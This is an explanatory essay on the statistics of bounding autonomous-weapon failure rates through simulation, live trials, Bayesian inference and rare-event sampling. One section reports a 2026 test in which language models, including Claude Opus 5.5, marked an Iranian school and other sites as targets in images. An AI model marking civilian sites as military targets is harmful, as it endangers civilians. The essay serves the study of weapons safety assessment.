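# Whether failures found in simulation can bound the real-world risk of autonomous weapons

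## What would it take for simulation to bound the risk of an autonomous weapon?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition covers weapons whose operator can watch and call off an attack, provided the weapon needs no order to go ahead. A missile that homes in on a tank chosen by the operator is only semi-autonomous, because the operator selected the target. A loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to hit) is autonomous if its task is to attack any tank of a certain model, because nobody has selected a particular tank. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions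 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what the term means, but the statistical problem is much the same whichever definition is used.

The main failure to bound is the unintended engagement, an attack on a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense's definition also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Department's list of causes includes coding errors, human mistakes, jamming, decoys and battlefield situations that nobody anticipated. A weapon with every component working can still attack a bus because its designers did not anticipate how one would look in certain lighting.

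Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. The aim is not zero failures, since a weapon that never fired would achieve that. Whoever judges what is acceptable therefore needs some idea of how often the weapon will go wrong, as well as how badly.

Live trials are a poor way to measure an autonomous weapon's risk because they are expensive and sometimes dangerous. They are also poorly suited to measuring tail risk, the risk from very rare and very harmful events, because the worst failures may be so rare that a few hundred firings would probably miss them. So testers use a simulator, a computer model of the weapon, its sensors and its surroundings that can run a whole engagement without endangering anyone. Each run needs a scenario, which is a full set of conditions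 covering terrain, weather, other actors, threats and sensor noise.

The people who approve weapons would like simulation runs to give them a bound, meaning an upper limit on the failure probability, with a confidence level and a list of assumptions. An example is "with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one use in 100,000 ends in an unintended engagement, if the weapon stays within this region and faces these threats". A bound is stronger than an estimate, because testers may think the most likely failure rate is one in a million and still be unable to rule out one in a thousand.

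### Three tasks for a simulator

Engineers who test driverless cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems have the same difficulty, and most of the methods come from them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three tasks. Each starts from a safety property, a rule that a run must not break. One of the survey's examples is that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The tester then subjects the simulated system to disturbances, such as a gust, a pedestrian who steps out or an error in a sensor reading. Here $x$ is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, in effect a scenario, $f(x)$ is what then happens in the simulator, and $\psi$ is the safety property.

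A rule for what counts as a failure is harder to write for a weapon than for aircraft. A simulator can measure the distance between aircraft, but whether an engagement was unintended depends on what the operator meant. Testers therefore have to label every person and object in every scenario beforehand as an intended target or not, and any mistake in the labels carries over into the results.

Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

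$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

A search for failures in simulation can stop at the first one it finds, and it doesn't involve probabilities. It produces a counterexample, a run that engineers can replay and study to try to fix the failure.

Most-likely failure analysis adds a model $p(x)$ of how probable each scenario is, which the testers build from expert judgement or from data, and looks for the failing scenario that scores highest:

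$$\arg\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{such that } f(x) \notin \psi.$$

Searching for the most likely failure keeps engineers from spending months on one that requires several rare conditions at once. But the result is easy to misread, because the most likely failure may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure. Suppose the most likely failing scenario has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 other failing scenarios have a probability of one in ten million each. Together, the others have a probability of one in a thousand, which is 1,000 times that of the most likely scenario.

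Failure probability estimation goes after that total:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a run that ends in failure and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all scenarios, each weighted by its probability under the model. Corso and colleagues note that estimating this failure probability is the task that matters for acceptance and certification. Computing the average when failures are rare is a separate problem. Even an exact average would describe only the simulator, because every term in the formula, including the weights, comes from it.

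### The simulated and the real failure probability

Call the probabilities that the analyst gives to scenarios the assumed distribution, $Q$ (the $p(x)$ of the formulas above), and the probabilities with which scenarios occur in real use the operational distribution, $P$. Let $F_{\text{sim}}$ be the set of scenarios in which the simulated weapon fails and $F_{\text{real}}$ the set in which the real one does. Then

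$$p_{\text{sim}} = Q(F_{\text{sim}}), \qquad p_{\text{real}} = P(F_{\text{real}}).$$

The real failure probability $p_{\text{real}}$ is the total operational probability of the scenarios in which the real weapon fails. The simulated failure probability $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the corresponding probability in the model. A tester can calculate $p_{\text{sim}}$ as precisely as computing time allows, but the danger to people under the weapon's flight path depends only on $p_{\text{real}}$.

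The two can differ because the analysts gave scenarios the wrong probabilities, because the simulated weapon or its surroundings behave differently from the real ones, or because the simulator cannot represent some condition that occurs in war. An invented example illustrates all three. A munition is designed to attack air-defence radars, and in simulation it fails only at dusk with dust in the air, when it misidentifies a lorry with a roof rack as a radar vehicle. The analysts expect that situation in one use out of 100,000, so $p_{\text{sim}}$ is 1 in 100,000.

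The army then sends the munition to a drier region, where dusty dusks with lorries are ten times as common. The failure rate rises to 10 in 100,000, although the weapon has not changed. Unlike the simulated camera, the real one also flares in low sun, so the munition makes the same mistake in clear air. This adds 5 failures per 100,000. Civilians in the area have also begun to carry satellite dishes on their lorries. The simulator does not include these dishes, and they add another 20. The real rate is 35 in 100,000, compared with 1 in simulation.

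The same sum holds in general. If $S$ is the set of scenarios that the simulator can represent, then

$$p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{sim}} = \big[P(F_{\text{sim}}) - Q(F_{\text{sim}})\big] + \big[P(F_{\text{real}} \cap S) - P(F_{\text{sim}})\big] + P(F_{\text{real}} \setminus S).$$

The first bracket is the error from wrong scenario probabilities (9 in the example), the second is the error from wrong simulator behaviour (5), and the last term is the probability of failures under missing conditions (20). Either bracket can be negative. For example, a crude simulator may confuse the weapon's camera more than the real world would, which makes $p_{\text{sim}}$ too high. The last term cannot be negative, so missing conditions can only make the real weapon worse than the simulated one.

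Bounding $p_{\text{real}}$ requires an upper limit on $p_{\text{sim}}$, which finite runs only estimate, and on each of the three errors. These limits can be loose. For instance, the analyst does not need the true probability of every scenario, only good grounds to say that the failing ones are at most, say, ten times as common in reality as they are under $Q$. More runs of the same simulator tighten only the limit on $p_{\text{sim}}$. The limits on the errors have to come from records of real operations, live trials, or an argument about what the simulator leaves out.

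### Why one failure sets no limit, and neither does an empty search

Two hypothetical weapons use the same recognition software. A falsification program finds that each will attack a tractor towing a covered trailer when it sees the tractor from behind against a low sun. The two test reports are identical. One weapon patrols farmland at harvest time and encounters this scene once in 100 uses, while the other patrols desert and encounters it once in 100 million. Over 10,000 uses, the farmland weapon will attack about 100 tractors, and the desert weapon has about one chance in 10,000 of attacking any.

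The counterexample doesn't distinguish the two, because they differ only in $P$, which falsification doesn't use. It also doesn't show how many other failures the search missed. At most, a found failure gives a lower bound on $p_{\text{real}}$. If the real weapon fails under the same conditions, and the probability of those conditions is known, then $p_{\text{real}}$ is at least that probability. Even this requires a range of failing conditions, because one exact combination of sun angle, speed and sensor noise will almost never recur.

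A search that finds no failures does not prove that a weapon is safe. Suppose a program has run a million simulations of a third weapon and found nothing wrong. Those runs are not a random sample, because a falsification program usually works from a cost function, a score for how near each run came to failure, and moves towards the scenarios that look most dangerous. Corso and colleagues point out that such a search can get caught in a local minimum, where every small change to the scenario makes the run look safer although much worse scenarios lie elsewhere. This is a danger with a weapon that misreads images, because a recognition error can appear suddenly, without a series of near misses to guide the search towards it.

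The number of possible scenarios also limits how much simulation can cover. If ten quantities describe a scenario and each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations. A million runs without repeats would cover one in 10,000 of them. Real scenarios involve far more than ten quantities, and their events unfold over time, which multiplies the possibilities again.

So how much a search that finds no failures tells the testers depends on what they know about its coverage, meaning how much of the scenario space it examined. Corso and colleagues describe several measures of coverage. One is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in the scenario space that contains no tested point. Dispersion gives the size of the largest gap in the testing, but not the probability that a scenario falls in that gap. The untested scenarios could be very rare or occur every day. If testers instead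 draw scenarios at random from $Q$, the share of failures is evidence about $p_{\text{sim}}$, and a long run without any failure supports an upper limit on it.

The best possible search would be a mathematical proof that the simulated weapon fails in no scenario. Formal verification can provide such proofs for small systems, but often not for large ones. Such a proof would make $F_{\text{sim}}$ empty and $p_{\text{sim}}$ zero, so the choice of $Q$ would no longer matter. The other two errors would remain, because the real camera would still flare in low sun and the real lorries would still carry dishes that the simulator lacks.

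### A rate within a scenario: the Minab test

A November 2026 test produced a figure that is not a failure rate in use, though it is easily mistaken for one. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to mark targets in drone and satellite images. Vals AI is a company that evaluates such models. Some images were real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex. According to Vals AI, a US strike in February 2026 hit the school and killed over 150 civilians, mostly children.

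Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. That was 22 of 32 trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, which cites Tech Times. A trial counted if the model drew a box that covered the building or placed a point inside its outline. The small number of trials makes the estimated rate imprecise. If the trials were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 82 per cent.

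Even an exact 69 per cent would only be the rate at which this model marks the school when it is looking at Minab, in a group of scenarios that share the same photographs and much the same request. The test does not measure how often a weapon would meet a place like Minab, which the researchers chose for its history rather than at random. If every mark led to an attack, the same 69 per cent would add about 7 unintended engagements per 100 uses if one use in ten involved such a site, but about 7 per 100,000 if one use in 10,000 did.

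A mark is also not the same as an attack. Vals AI states that it did not establish how effective the models would be in a deployed weapon or specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. IBTimes UK adds that the test does not show that any of these models played a part in the real strike. The rate is for one model, and OpenAI's three models never marked the school on the same plain request, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*.

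NDTV also reports that Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses to plain requests about the drone images, which is close to the school figure but measures something different. The images show a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which Jaff and Ozerov built as a three-dimensional scene with almost 200 camera views. An average over many views is closer in form to $p_{\text{sim}}$ than the school figure is, and the scene's mix of trenches, villages and ambulances corresponds to $Q$. But the researchers chose that mix. A marked target may also well have been an armoured vehicle, so the 71 per cent measures how readily the model marks targets, correctly or not.

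## How many trials without a failure would show that failure is rare?

In the Minab test, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school often enough for the testers to estimate a failure rate. But a weapon close to acceptance should complete its trials without an unintended engagement, and its testers then have to work out what those trials show about its failure rate.

Suppose that every trial has the same probability $p$ of failure and that no trial affects another. The weapon gets through one trial with probability $1-p$ and through $n$ trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. A weapon that fails once in ten uses would get through 100 trials about once in 38,000 attempts, so a clean run of 100 is strong evidence against so high a rate. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses would get through the same 100 trials nine times out of ten, and the clean run hardly counts against it. By convention, testers rule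 out every $p$ that would have given the clean run a chance of 5 per cent or less:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$, the number of trials needed is roughly $3/p$. Conversely, $n$ trials without a failure give an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence.

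If one trial fails, the tester has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

$$(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05.$$

The 3 in the approximation then becomes 4.74.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.74 million |

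Allowing a single failure therefore raises the number of trials needed by almost 60 per cent. But the tester has to decide before starting how many failures to allow. Someone who plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then decides to carry on to 4,742 has given the weapon two chances to pass. A weapon that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass this test about 7.6 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent.

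Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95 per cent means a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the trials without a failure. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

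The formula also depends on its two assumptions. A hundred firings at the same target on the same clear afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because whatever went right the first time will probably go right again. The limit also holds only for the mix of conditions from which the trials came. In a simulator, testers can satisfy both assumptions by drawing each scenario independently from $Q$. On a test range, the weather and the budget usually determine the conditions.

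### From driverless cars to flight software

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a driverless car is no worse than that:

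$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. These distances are only enough to set an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate the rate itself to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths, which at the rate for human drivers would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

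Aircraft software has to meet far stricter requirements. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a typical requirement of the time, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. This corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy of the software would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

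Butler and Finelli then examined ways engineers hoped to avoid the wait. One was to fix each bug as it appeared, test again, and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as its programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs had been removed, but at ten inputs a second the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

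The other hope was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Testers cannot confirm independence by collecting more data either, because to show that joint failures are that rare, they would have to run the combined system for as long as they would have to run a single program to show the same failure rate.

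Multiplying failure rates can also understate the risk from a weapon that attacks only if two recognition programs agree. Suppose that 1 per cent of scenes are hard, that each program fails on a tenth of these and that neither fails on an easy scene. Each program then fails once in 1,000 scenes. Even if their errors within the hard scenes are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 scenes, because the same scenes are hard for both programs. Multiplying the two overall rates would give once in a million.

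Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish failure rates below about one in ten million hours, but they accept that it can measure more modest reliability. Their argument may therefore not apply to a weapon that nobody expects to be as safe as an airliner. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, partly because their designers trade safety from faults against safety from the enemy. Statistical testing could check a limit of one unintended engagement in 10,000 uses, though the cost of the 29,956 trials required is an obstacle.

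### An even chance of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect from a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate before the test) and updates it with the results. To represent an observer who knows nothing, they gave every failure rate $\lambda$ the same weight. After a clean run the weight on each rate is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, the chance that a system with that rate would have survived. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time $t$ over these weights gives

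$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t = t_0$, the probability of running without failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. Similarly, a weapon that has fired 100 times without failing has about an even chance of firing another 100 times without failing.

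This result is consistent with the limit of $3/n$, though it seems much worse. Under the same prior, the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below $3/t_0$, but a rate well below that limit can still easily produce a failure in the next $t_0$ hours.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that a prior of total ignorance is unrealistic, since engineers know something about what they have built. They therefore ask what a tester would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the tester must already put that chance at 46 per cent, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

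### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers often have good evidence before the trials, such as proofs about part of the software or the record of earlier systems from the same team, but it is difficult to turn that evidence into a prior. A complete prior assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and nobody can justify that much detail. Zhao and colleagues point out that when the data contain few or no failures, the details an analyst adds for mathematical convenience can determine the result.

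Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others have developed a way round this called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor has to state only beliefs they can defend. In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to driverless cars, the main one is a confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. For example, an assessor might be 80 per cent confident that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least support to the claim and calculates the confidence in the claim under that prior.

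When there are no failures, the worst prior is simple. It puts the whole of $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal, and the rest just above the claimed limit $p$, at the lowest rate that breaks the claim. The second group is then as hard as possible to tell apart from the first. After $n$ clean trials, the confidence that the failure probability is at most $p$ is at least

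$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Take a claimed limit of 1 in 1,000, an engineering goal of 1 in 10,000 and a required confidence of 95 per cent. The formula gives these numbers of trials:

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 3,270 |
| 80 per cent | 1,731 |
| 90 per cent | 830 |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

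An assessor who starts out 80 per cent sure that the weapon beats the goal of 1 failure in 10,000 needs over 1,200 fewer trials than the 2,995 that the zero-failure formula requires, but one who starts at 50 per cent needs no fewer. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The last row shows why critics object that the claim rests on the prior. An assessor who starts out 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 is already at least that sure that it is below 1 in 1,000, and so needs no trials.

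The method can be defended on the grounds that it at least makes the assumption explicit, so a regulator can see the 80 per cent and ask where it came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking past systems that passed similar checks, finding the fraction that proved after long use to meet the goal, and lowering that figure out of prudence. For autonomous weapons, that history is thin and much of it is secret. Zhao and colleagues also allow prior confidence to come from simulation. For a weapon this would be a mistake unless someone had first tested the simulator against reality. Otherwise the simulator's errors would carry over into the assessor's prior, and a few dozen live firings would be most unlikely to reveal them.

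A "conservative" analysis in this sense is cautious only about the prior, and only for one claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the prior that gives least support to a limit on the failure rate differs from the one that gives least support to a prediction of, say, 500 further uses without failure. An assessor therefore cannot work out one cautious prior and use it for every claim. A cautious prior also does not protect against a wrong model of the trials. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier results in which small departures from independence between trials significantly affected what an assessor could claim.

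A cautious calculation can also go wrong if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by braking when it should not or by failing to brake when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A weapon's test log also needs to record the type of failure, because attacking a bus and missing a tank are both failures, but only the attack on the bus is an unintended engagement.

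Interventions matter even more in weapons tests than in tests of self-driving cars. When a car's safety monitor brakes, nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it. A safety officer who calls off a doubtful attack on a test range leaves the same gap. If the testers count that trial as a success, the lack of failures is partly due to the officer.

### Live firings and software updates

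A live firing usually destroys the munition, and it needs a range, targets and a crew. Thirty firings without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 10. A hundred give 1 in 34, and a limit of 1 in 100 would take 300. These limits may be good enough to show that a weapon usually works, but they do not rule out unintended engagements at a rate that no commander would tolerate.

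At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, an army that uses a weapon 10,000 times should expect one unintended engagement. The chance of at least one is 63 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. To show by live firing that the rate is no higher than this, the army would need 29,956 firings without a failure, about three times as many weapons as it means to use. The ratio is about the same for a stock of any size, if the army wants to show that using the whole stock would cause no more than one expected failure.

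Testers can run many more trials if the weapon does not have to explode. They can mount its sensor and software on an aircraft, fly it over a test range, and record what the weapon would have attacked. These flights test recognition, where many unintended engagements would begin, but they do not test what can go wrong after launch. Even so, 30,000 independent flights over varied ground would be an enormous programme.

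The count also applies to only one version of the software. Suppose a weapon completes 2,000 clean trials, attacks the wrong vehicle in the next one, receives a fix and then completes another 1,000 clean trials. On the strictest view, only the last 1,000 count for the repaired weapon, which gives a limit of 3 in 1,000. The first 2,000 tested the old version, and the fix may have introduced a new error. Littlewood and Strigini observe that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure.

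Repeatedly testing a system and fixing its faults also brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults appear first and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that during testing of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

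Discarding all the earlier evidence seems wasteful when a change is small. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to keep part of it. Their example is a driverless car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces the summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. By their calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones. Each further winter scenario adds less, because winter driving cannot reduce the assessor's 10 per cent doubt that summer is as safe.

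That rate of about eight old trials for one new one comes from a favourable case, in which the car was the same and its surroundings had become easier. An army that moves a weapon from a damp region to a dusty one may have no reason to believe that the new conditions are at least as easy, and then the old trials can't replace new ones in this way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software for future work. Zhao and colleagues had already extended the method to new versions of a vehicle, but the assessor must still justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates compare. Such a belief is hard to justify for a recognition program that engineers have retrained on new images, because retraining can change how the program responds to scenes unrelated to the error they wanted to remove.

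### Thirty million simulated runs

Simulation removes the shortage of trials. If a simulated engagement takes a minute of computing, 1,000 processors can complete 30 million in three weeks, and repeat them after every software update. Butler and Finelli calculated that, if each test took a tenth of a second, a flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days. A weapon that attacks once per use is much closer to the second system. But Butler and Finelli warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to test per input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right.

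Suppose that testers draw 30 million scenarios at random from $Q$ and see no unintended engagement. The upper limit on $p_{\text{sim}}$ is then 3 divided by 30 million, or 1 in 10 million, at 95 per cent confidence. Live firing could never set a limit nearly that low. But the runs alone set no limit on $p_{\text{real}}$. For example, once engineers had fixed its trouble with roof racks, the radar-hunting munition described earlier could pass all 30 million runs and still attack lorries with satellite dishes in 20 of every 100,000 uses, 2,000 times the simulated limit. Setting a limit on $p_{\text{real}}$ takes evidence from outside the simulator, such as matched trials, in which testers repeat a live trial in the simulator under the same conditions.

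## How are simulated failures turned into a probability?

A series of runs without a failure gives an upper limit on $p_{\text{sim}}$. But a falsification program has often found failures already, and the testers then need to know how probable those failures are. The simplest method is plain Monte Carlo sampling. The testers draw $N$ scenarios at random from $Q$, simulate each one and divide the number of failures by $N$. When failures are rare, the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is about this fraction of $p_{\text{sim}}$:

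$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N p_{\text{sim}}}}.$$

Since $N p_{\text{sim}}$ is the expected number of failures, a standard error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. For a weapon that fails once in a million runs, that means 100 million runs. These would take the 1,000 processors in the earlier example ten weeks, almost all of it spent simulating engagements without a failure.

### Importance sampling

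Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The testers draw scenarios from a sampling distribution $q$, which favours dangerous conditions, instead of from $Q$. The estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i) \notin \psi\}\,\frac{Q(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Each run is given the weight $Q(x)/q(x)$. If $q$ produces a scenario 100 times as often as $Q$ does, each failure in that scenario counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because a failing scenario is drawn with probability $q(x)$ and contributes $Q(x)/q(x)$ when drawn, so its average contribution per run is $Q(x)$. The sum of $Q(x)$ over all failing scenarios is $p_{\text{sim}}$. This works only if $q$ can produce every failing scenario that is possible under $Q$.

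Suppose that dusty dusks make up 1 in 1,000 scenarios under $Q$, and that a simulated munition attacks a lorry in 2 per cent of them and never in other conditions. Then $p_{\text{sim}}$ is 2 in 100,000. The testers, who do not know this, choose a $q$ that draws half its scenarios from dusty dusks. Each dusty dusk then has a weight of 0.001 divided by 0.5, or 0.002, and every other scenario has a weight of 0.999 divided by 0.5, or about 2. In 10,000 runs the testers see about 5,000 dusty dusks and 100 failures. The failures' weights total 0.2, which divided by 10,000 runs gives an estimate of 2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 10 per cent of the estimate. Plain Monte Carlo would need 5 million runs to reach the same standard error.

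Such an estimate can go wrong because it can depend heavily on whether one failure turns up in conditions the testers rarely simulated. If a single run outside the dusty dusks had failed, its weight of about 2 would have raised the estimate from 2 to 22 in 100,000.

The ideal $q$ would draw only failing scenarios, in proportion to their probability under $Q$. Every run would then fail and have the same weight, $p_{\text{sim}}$, so one run would be enough. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing $p_{\text{sim}}$ and where the failures are, so practical methods approximate it.

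### Reaching rare failures in stages

Most of these methods need a score for how close each run came to failure. For the munition, this could be the recognition program's confidence that a lorry is a radar vehicle. The munition would attack whenever the score was above 0.9.

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as bell curves over the amount of dust and the angle of the sun. The testers draw perhaps 1,000 scenarios and keep the 100 with the highest scores. They fit a bell curve to these 100, weighting each to correct for how it was drawn, and draw the next 1,000 from that curve. In each fit, they try to minimize cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between the curve and the ideal distribution. The scores rise each round until many runs end in failure, and the testers use the last curve as $q$. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance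 Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, point out that the result depends heavily on the family. A single bell curve, for example, has only one peak, so it can't represent failures that occur under two very different sets of conditions.

Multilevel splitting does not need such a family. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones:

$$p_{\text{sim}} = P(g > \gamma_1)\; P(g > \gamma_2 \mid g > \gamma_1) \cdots P(g > \gamma_K \mid g > \gamma_{K-1}),$$

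where $g$ is the score and $\gamma_K$ is the level at which the weapon fails. The testers draw scenarios from $Q$ and keep those that pass the first level. They copy the survivors, change each copy slightly, accept or reject the changes so that the copies still follow $Q$ above that level, and see how many pass the next one. If one scenario in ten passes at each of six levels, the failure probability is one in a million. With 10,000 independent scenarios at each level, 60,000 in all, the standard error would be about 7 per cent. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 185 million runs for the same precision. In practice the saving is smaller, because copies resemble their originals and making them takes extra runs.

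A weapon's recognition errors may not suit this staged approach, since they can appear suddenly and leave few scenarios at the intermediate levels.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the levels with a gradual penalty. If $m(x)$ is the margin by which a run avoided failure, and zero for a run that failed, stage $k$ gives each scenario the relative weight

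$$\rho_k(x) = Q(x)\,e^{-\beta_k m(x)}.$$

At the start $\beta_0$ is zero and the scenarios follow $Q$. As $\beta_k$ grows, safe scenarios become steadily rarer. Let $Z_k$ be the total of $\rho_k$ over all scenarios. Sinha and colleagues estimate how much this total shrinks from one stage to the next by comparing samples from both:

$$\frac{Z_k}{Z_{k-1}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{k-1}\!\left[\sqrt{\rho_k/\rho_{k-1}}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{k}\!\left[\sqrt{\rho_{k-1}/\rho_k}\right]}.$$

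The square roots come from a "bridge", an intermediate distribution that overlaps with both stages. The failure probability is the product of all the ratios and the share of the last samples that fail. The method also uses gradients to find the small changes to a scenario that would reduce the margin fastest, and a neural network to reshape the scenario space so that neighbouring stages overlap more.

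Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on a mathematical test problem, a toy car that must climb a hill, two rocket designs landing in gusty wind, and two programs that drive a racing car. Each method had the same number of runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. For the safer rocket, which missed its landing pad in 2.3 runs per 100,000, the mean squared error of plain Monte Carlo was about 108 times that of bridge sampling, so plain Monte Carlo would need about 108 times as many runs to match it. The factor was about 5 and 8 for the two racing programs and only 2.6 for the hill-climbing car. Multilevel splitting did worse than plain Monte Carlo on the hill-climbing car, because the failures formed an irregular region that the altered copies moved through poorly.

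The saving also depends on how rare the failures are. Sinha and colleagues calculate that it grows roughly as $1/(p\,(\ln p)^2)$, where $p$ is the failure rate, so it should be about 250 times larger for a rate of one in a million than for one in 1,000. Their hill-climbing car also shows that a proof can cover only a narrow set of conditions. Its controller was formally proven to succeed from a range of starting positions with the car at rest, but with a small random starting speed it failed in 1.6 runs per 100,000.

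### Disturbances that unfold over time

A scenario for a missile or an aircraft is a sequence of disturbances. If $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of disturbance $x_t$ when the system is in state $s_t$, and $q$ is the density from which the testers draw it, the weight of the whole run is a product over all its time steps:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

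A run's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, so small mismatches compound. Over 200 steps, a ratio of 0.9 at every step gives a weight of about 7 in ten billion, while a ratio of 1.1 gives about 190 million. A few runs with very large weights can then dominate the estimate, and a badly chosen $q$ may give a worse estimate than not using importance sampling.

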